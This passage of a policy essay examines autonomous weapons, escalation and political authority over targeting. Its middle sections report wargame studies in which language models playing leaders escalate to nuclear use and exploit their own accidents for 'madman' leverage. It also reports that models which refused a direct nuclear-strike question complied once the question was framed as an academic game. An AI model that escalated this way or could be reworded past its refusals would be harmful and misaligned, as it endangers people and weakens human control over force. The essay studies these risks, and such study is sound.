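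Horowitz and colleagues think the threat to submarines is overstated. To attack one, a navy has to detect it, classify it, keep track of it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. A disarming strike would require doing this to every enemy submarine at nearly the same time. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited batteries and slow communications. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, likewise finds that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on whether countries can still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

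Horowitz and colleagues have the better argument on the engineering, but they accept that perceptions matter too. If leaders wrongly believe that autonomous weapons have made their submarines vulnerable, they may put nuclear forces on higher alert or delegate the authority to launch. The danger from a drone attack on a shared radar would then go far beyond the damage it did.

### Signals that neither side can read

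Governments also send messages through their choice of targets, as American officials tried to do with the depot at Xom Bang in 1965. This works only if the enemy thinks somebody chose the target. When an autonomous weapon attacks, the enemy cannot easily tell whether the attacking government ordered the strike or whether a careless rule or a malfunction caused it. Restraint is just as ambiguous, since drones may stop firing because they were ordered to or because they ran out of missiles.

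A government whose weapons attacked by mistake might try to explain by telephone. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis for a similar purpose. But an aggressor could also claim that its attack was a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer propose putting tamper-resistant recorders in weapons so that inspectors could check whether a country had used them illegally. The recordings might also help a government prove that it had made a mistake, but probably not within thirty minutes.

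Leaders may also give up control on purpose to make a threat more convincing. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an experiment set in a future Russian invasion of Estonia, explores this possibility for nuclear weapons. An enemy may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, but that doubt matters less if the leader has switched on a system that will launch automatically. But the leader may then be unable to withdraw the threat.

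*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, in which some players set their conventional forces on "full auto" to signal resolve. Sauer recounts that in one case this led to inadvertent escalation, because the automated systems used force in a situation that nobody had anticipated and in which the players had not intended to fight.

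This is the most relevant experiment on autonomous weapons and escalation because it involved automated forces and not just automated advice, but it is very limited evidence. One case shows that the sequence is conceivable but not how likely it is, and the behaviour of simulated forces depends on what a game's designers assume about them. Wong and colleagues recommended more wargames at both the operational and strategic levels. The human part of the result seems easier to believe, that players who wanted to look determined removed the controls that would have protected them from a mistake.

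### Language models in simulated crises

Most later experiments have replaced the human players with language models. The early ones used models that are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an influential 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Copies of a model played the leaders of eight fictional countries. The leaders could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences.

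All five models escalated at first by a statistically significant amount, and some of the increases were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. Most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear weapons in a few cases.

The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded. They also failed to vary their play sensibly when told that the people they were simulating had different characters. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites further work by Shrivastava and colleagues that found models inconsistent in military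 crises, which would make a model an unreliable adviser even if it were peaceful on average.

Kenneth Payne, who had expected tactical AI to move decisions towards the battlefield, has since run a much more elaborate experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

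At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats made opponents back down only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them. In games with a deadline, it won 75 percent and used the weapons every time. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

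He also simulated accidents by giving the computer a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only that model was told. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when an accident replaced a less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2. Models sometimes treated their own accidents as an advantage. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now think it unpredictable.

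The high rate of nuclear use should not be taken as a forecast, because the countries were fictional, every game produced a winner, and Payne briefed one side's leader as risk-tolerant. Some scenarios also included a warning to the models that their opportunity might not come again. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The accidents are more informative, because they show how a crisis can get worse when only one side knows that its attack was an accident. That side can explain the accident or exploit it, and its opponent has to guess which it is doing.

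Other recent studies suggest that a model's behavior depends heavily on how people set it up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier wargame with two simple, non-technical changes and got substantially less escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a game in which two countries compete for a fictional resource. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds, so each model decided only the last. They varied only the language of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game.

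In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They wrote "We Don't Know" in the subtitle as their answer to the title's question.

### From advising leaders to choosing targets

Payne's results can't be used to estimate how often a loitering munition such as the Harpy would start a war, because a model that plays a president does a very different job from a weapon. The model reads a description of a crisis and picks a national policy, whereas the Harpy compares radio signals with a library. The Harpy doesn't assess its opponent's resolve and can't become more aggressive because a deadline is near.

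The simulations are more relevant to an AI agent that receives a broad aim, such as keeping control of an area of airspace, and chooses its own targets. Such an agent might well be a language model and could be sensitive to the wording of its orders. A commander who wrote "before midnight" might get a different target list from one who left it out. None of the experiments tested for this, but they give good reason to do so before using such an agent.

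A leader who approves targets could deliberately escalate on bad advice if the software consistently recommends a stronger response than human experts would. Because the leader would still be making the decision, this would be a failure of judgement rather than a loss of political control.

### Reasons for doubt

Human control of weapons is not always safe, because people also escalate wars without permission. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authority from Moscow and killed its pilot. An autonomous missile battery with a strict rule against firing would not have fired.

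But the officers fired at one aircraft, and Kennedy had time to decide against retaliating. Sauer argues that people are less likely than machines to all make the same mistake at once. If a software fault makes one drone misread sun glint, every drone with that software may misread it in the same lighting. Human error is probably more frequent but easier to contain.

Losing a drone also appears to provoke less anger than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off. He said they might have killed 150 people, which he called out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

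These cases are encouraging because they show that leaders can treat drones as expendable. But in both, people decided how to respond and had hours or days to do it, so they are not evidence that a drone's software would respond with the same restraint unless somebody had programmed it to.

Drone incidents do not always stay small. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the vehicle controlling it. Syrian air defences brought down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel responded by attacking a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets. The exchange escalated within hours, with people making the decisions, and ended that day after both sides had time to consider going further.

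Ships have carried automatic guns for decades, and the C-RAM system has protected bases from rockets. None of these automatic defences has started a war. Horowitz and colleagues find no known case of an accidental war of any kind, although accidents have often raised tensions.

The record of automatic defences is strong evidence about weapons that shoot at incoming missiles and shells. These weapons destroy what has been fired but do not attack whoever fired it. Luck has also helped prevent escalation when they have hit the wrong target. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Britain was an ally and had no reason to suspect an attack. If the British jet had belonged to a wary neighbour, the consequences could have been much worse. The record would therefore justify more confidence in defensive guns than in patrols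 that can shoot back at drones, ships or airfields.

The best reply is that engineers can give machines firm limits. A frightened crew might ignore an order not to fire, but a drone with a working cap of two shots will not fire a third. In the example of the strait, a cap or a default to cease was enough to prevent the deaths, and neither required the drones to understand politics.

However, the limit has to be built into the weapon's controls, for example as a lock on the firing circuit, because a lock doesn't weaken under pressure as a model's learned restraint can. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's games largely gave way when a deadline approached, although it still stopped short of choosing all-out war.

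Governments could still remove the requirement for human permission to attack. The players in RAND's wargame chose full automation to look resolute, and real governments would have a further motive, since a force that waits for permission may lose to one that does not. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that his country would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. He conceded that this might have to change if a competitor was more willing to delegate. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to keep swarms apart and ban autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons, but thought countries would refuse to give up so much military advantage.

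Firm limits would therefore prevent most of the escalation described here if governments kept them in place during a crisis. Whether they did would depend more on the governments than on the machines. A leader who lifts the cap on a drone patrol to impress an enemy has made a political decision, even if he has not foreseen what the drones will do as a result.

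## Which rules protect political authority over targets

If escalation depends on whether governments keep firm limits in place, it matters what their written rules oblige them to do. Most rules on autonomous weapons require human judgement or control, which a sergeant could provide without the president being involved.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, is the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons of any military power. The 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It gives the president no role in approving targets.

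The requirement is mainly about design, since engineers must build the weapon so that people can use their judgement. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add it.

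Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. That flexibility is sensible for engineers, who have to design both ships' guns and long-range drones, but it means the directive doesn't settle how senior the person exercising the judgement must be.

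Civilian leaders do have a say in the weapons themselves. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy, a civilian whom the president appoints, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first review and its head of acquisition for the second. They check, for example, that the weapon's method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to anything other than the target, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

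The review comes closest to political approval of targets when somebody wants to change a weapon. Officials must review it again if its "intended target sets" differ substantially from those they approved. If they had approved a loitering munition for use against air-defence radars, for example, they would have to review it again if the army wanted it to attack fuel lorries too. But their approval applies to the weapon in any war, whereas NATO's governments approve target sets for a particular operation. If officials had approved the munition in 2024, they could not have known that a neutral country's technicians would be running some of the radars in 2027.

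The directive would probably not treat a strike on those technicians as a failure. It aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which are attacks that hit people or objects commanders or operators did not intend to target, or that cause unacceptable collateral damage. The pilot in the earlier example intended to hit the radar and did. Her government's intentions count in this test only as far as her orders and rules of engagement reflect them.

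Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion presumably covers decision-support systems such as Maven. If so, software that ranks thousands of targets does not need the review, even though a drone that picks one of six radars may need approval from some of the most senior officials in the Pentagon. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out operations would fit.

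Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes. The group wanted the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so the review is easiest to skip during a war.

### Rewriting the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It describes a chain that runs from "our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the people who carry out missions.

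This is the closest American policy comes to addressing Roff's worry about command. But the memorandum does not specify which decisions belong at which level, so a president could let majors approve every target and still leave the chain of command intact.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It was one of the few rules on military AI that protected a decision by a named political leader. Congress had already stated a similar policy in the defence act for 2025, so the principle has probably survived.

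In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the Pentagon's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A president could then not abolish the review by reissuing a directive. The draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel actually exercise judgement, a stronger requirement than having weapons that allow them to. It would also require that operators have a way to intervene and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

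The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Gillibrand's proposal was unusual because it would also have banned using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out. For conventional weapons, the draft protects the judgement of the same people as the directive does, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

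Rules of this kind also need staff to apply them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The draft act would give much of the testing to another office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

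### Which human has meaningful control?

Outside the United States, the most popular standard is "meaningful human control", a phrase Roff was trying to define in 2014. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, 42 states advocated it in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain also uses the phrase, but says this control comes through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles on AI set a standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

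Diplomats argue over these words because "meaningful" suggests a minimum that every state must meet, while "appropriate" lets each state decide more for itself. But none of the phrases specifies which human should have control.

These rules could be read as requiring control by a government. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and someone who understands it can be held responsible for what it does. If a government is among the relevant people, the drones that attacked the aid convoy in the earlier example fail the first condition, because they could not respond to a change of policy. States have not adopted this reading, and it would rule out many weapons that commanders now regard as under control.

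The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2019 the member states agreed on principles, one of which calls for states to operate new weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". In 2023 their experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

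The experts have since written a draft agreement, which they were still revising in June 2026. The 2025 versions called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and developed the same kinds of limits.

The Geneva texts of 2019 to 2025 require human control over a weapon's use and leave political approval of its targets to each state. Limits on types of target resemble a government's approval of target sets, and Sari showed that people normally set such limits before launch. But the texts don't say who must set them, so a lieutenant who entered a target profile into a launcher could satisfy the texts as well as a cabinet that had debated the profile.

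The CCW does not protect political authority over targets because it is a humanitarian treaty. The law of war mostly protects people from certain kinds of harm, whatever the war is for, and leaves states to organise their own chains of command. A lawful attack can still defeat the purpose of a war, but diplomats negotiating a humanitarian treaty have little reason to prevent that.

### The November 2026 review conference

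On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members ended their review conference in Geneva by extending the experts' mandate by two years. According to Jurist, the experts are to develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Supporters of a treaty had wanted a stronger commitment. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two earlier proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol would be a binding addition to the CCW. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The conference kept his end date but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

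Many other countries wanted binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes that figure as including states that were only open to negotiating. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Associated Press reported that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). The CCW works by consensus, so either country alone could have blocked a treaty mandate.

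A binding treaty would protect political authority only indirectly, but the effect could be large. A government gets more chances to reconsider if its weapons can operate for only an hour, even if a junior officer set the limit. A treaty could also restrain the other side's weapons, which a government's directives to its own forces cannot do. In the invented fight over the strait, South's cabinet would benefit from a cap on North's drones.

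### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two largest military powers have also discussed human control directly. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026).

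Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

China's general phrase about AI is therefore on record, but the only evidence for the specific promise about military decisions is Bessent's statement. China could disown his version without contradicting anything it has published. The promise Biden and Xi made in November 2024 was much narrower but better documented. Both governments' written accounts recorded that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each government can quote the other's text.

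Even a signed version would leave most of the question open, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target is "involved" in the decision. Bessent's wording would protect some person's judgement, but not necessarily either president's.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude model used in Maven, is about whether a supplier may restrict what an army does with AI. Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that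 might expose American systems to sabotage.

The government argues that elected leaders decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a company should not overrule them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. A president might decide to send autonomous drones against an invading fleet, then learn that a supplier's contract prohibits it. Voters could remove only the president, not the company's management, for a bad decision.

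The June memorandum turns this argument into policy. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations says this provision is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

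Anthropic defends limits largely on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger civilians and American troops. He accepted that national defence might eventually require such weapons and that military decisions belong to the government. On this view, the company is refusing to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the government can buy another one.

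Both sides have a point, because a supplier can limit a military in different ways. A restriction in a contract is known before a war starts, so a government can plan around it or choose another supplier. A company that could switch off a model during a campaign would have a power much closer to the government's own power to stop an attack. The Pentagon has good reason not to depend on a supplier with that power, whatever it thinks of the contract.

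A supplier also influences a model through training, even if it promises to allow any lawful use. Something in the training could lead a model to rank power stations below fuel depots, and staff who used it to draw up target lists might never notice. A government that wants the lists to reflect its own priorities has to test for this, even if the supplier objects to none of its plans.

Neither side's position would require political approval of targets. Anthropic's restriction would limit the government's freedom by keeping a person in the decision to attack, but that person could be a lieutenant. The Pentagon's policy would leave the government free to delegate as much as the law allows, even if that meant using less human judgement.

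In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation of Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (The Next Web, October 2026). In "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the appeals ruling as still standing in mid-November. The cases concern procurement powers and free speech, so even a final ruling would not establish who should approve a target.

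### What the rules leave to custom

The five components of political control show how much these rules leave out. The Geneva column covers the texts from 2019 to 2025.

| Component | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Geneva texts | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Not covered | Not covered | Constitutions and political practice |
| Approving classes of target | Senior officials approve them for a weapon, but not for a particular war | Limits on types of target, with no rule on who sets them | NATO or national targeting procedures |
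| Approving individual targets | Weapons must allow judgement by commanders and operators | Human judgement and control, at no particular level | Delegation by leaders and commanders |
| Imposing limits | Time and area must match what commanders and operators intend | Limits on duration, area and scale | Rules of engagement |
| Stopping | Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off | A limit on duration stops a weapon eventually | Orders, if they arrive in time |

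The rules are most specific about the weapon and the people nearest to it, and they rely on doctrine, orders and habit for the decisions that belong to governments. This has worked fairly well when leaders wanted to keep control and had time to exercise it. But a new administration can change the orders within weeks, as Trump did for strikes in Somalia, and a headquarters can adopt new targeting software without anyone checking whether the old procedures still suit it.

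### A rule for the strategic level

To protect the government's judgement, a rule would have to apply to operations as well as weapons. For each operation, a named political authority would have to approve the classes of target that machines may select or propose, the conditions for attacking them, and the date when the permission expires. Obama's 2013 procedures for counterterrorism strikes are a precedent, since they required time-limited plans.

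Suppose ministers had allowed the drones over the supply road to attack military fuel lorries for three days, but the permission would lapse if the drones were out of contact for six hours. If jamming began at midnight, the drones would lose their authority to fire at 6 a.m. The aid convoy could then pass later that morning, even though nobody had been able to tell the drones about it.

The rule would also have to cover software that only makes target lists. In the earlier example, staff could add thousands of men to a list by lowering a program's threshold. If ministers had approved the original threshold, the staff would have had to come back to them before changing it. A requirement to report after a certain number of strikes would give leaders an occasion to reconsider the war, as running out of targets used to do.

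Political leaders should still decide on some attacks even when the class of target is already approved. These include the first shot of a war, attacks on radars that serve nuclear forces, and attacks on sites where another country's personnel may be working. These cases are harder to recognise than to list, because someone would have to give the targeting staff what diplomats know and keep it up to date. Otherwise the rule would fail as the databases did in Belgrade.

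Approving classes of target, rather than each launch, mostly avoids Deveraux's objection. Units would seldom use the weapons if leaders had to approve every launch, but a ship's defensive gun would need only one standing permission to shoot at incoming missiles. The rule that permission lapses after lost contact would be a much greater drawback wherever the enemy jams communications. A government could accept the risk of a longer period before permission lapses, but it would have to decide that before launch.

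National law is a better place for such a rule than a humanitarian treaty, because states are unlikely to let one another decide which of their officials approves a target. A legislature could require written approvals and inspect them in secret afterwards. The main difficulty is that a government could comply by signing an approval for a target as broad as "enemy forces", so legislators would have to check what each approval allowed as well as whether it was signed.
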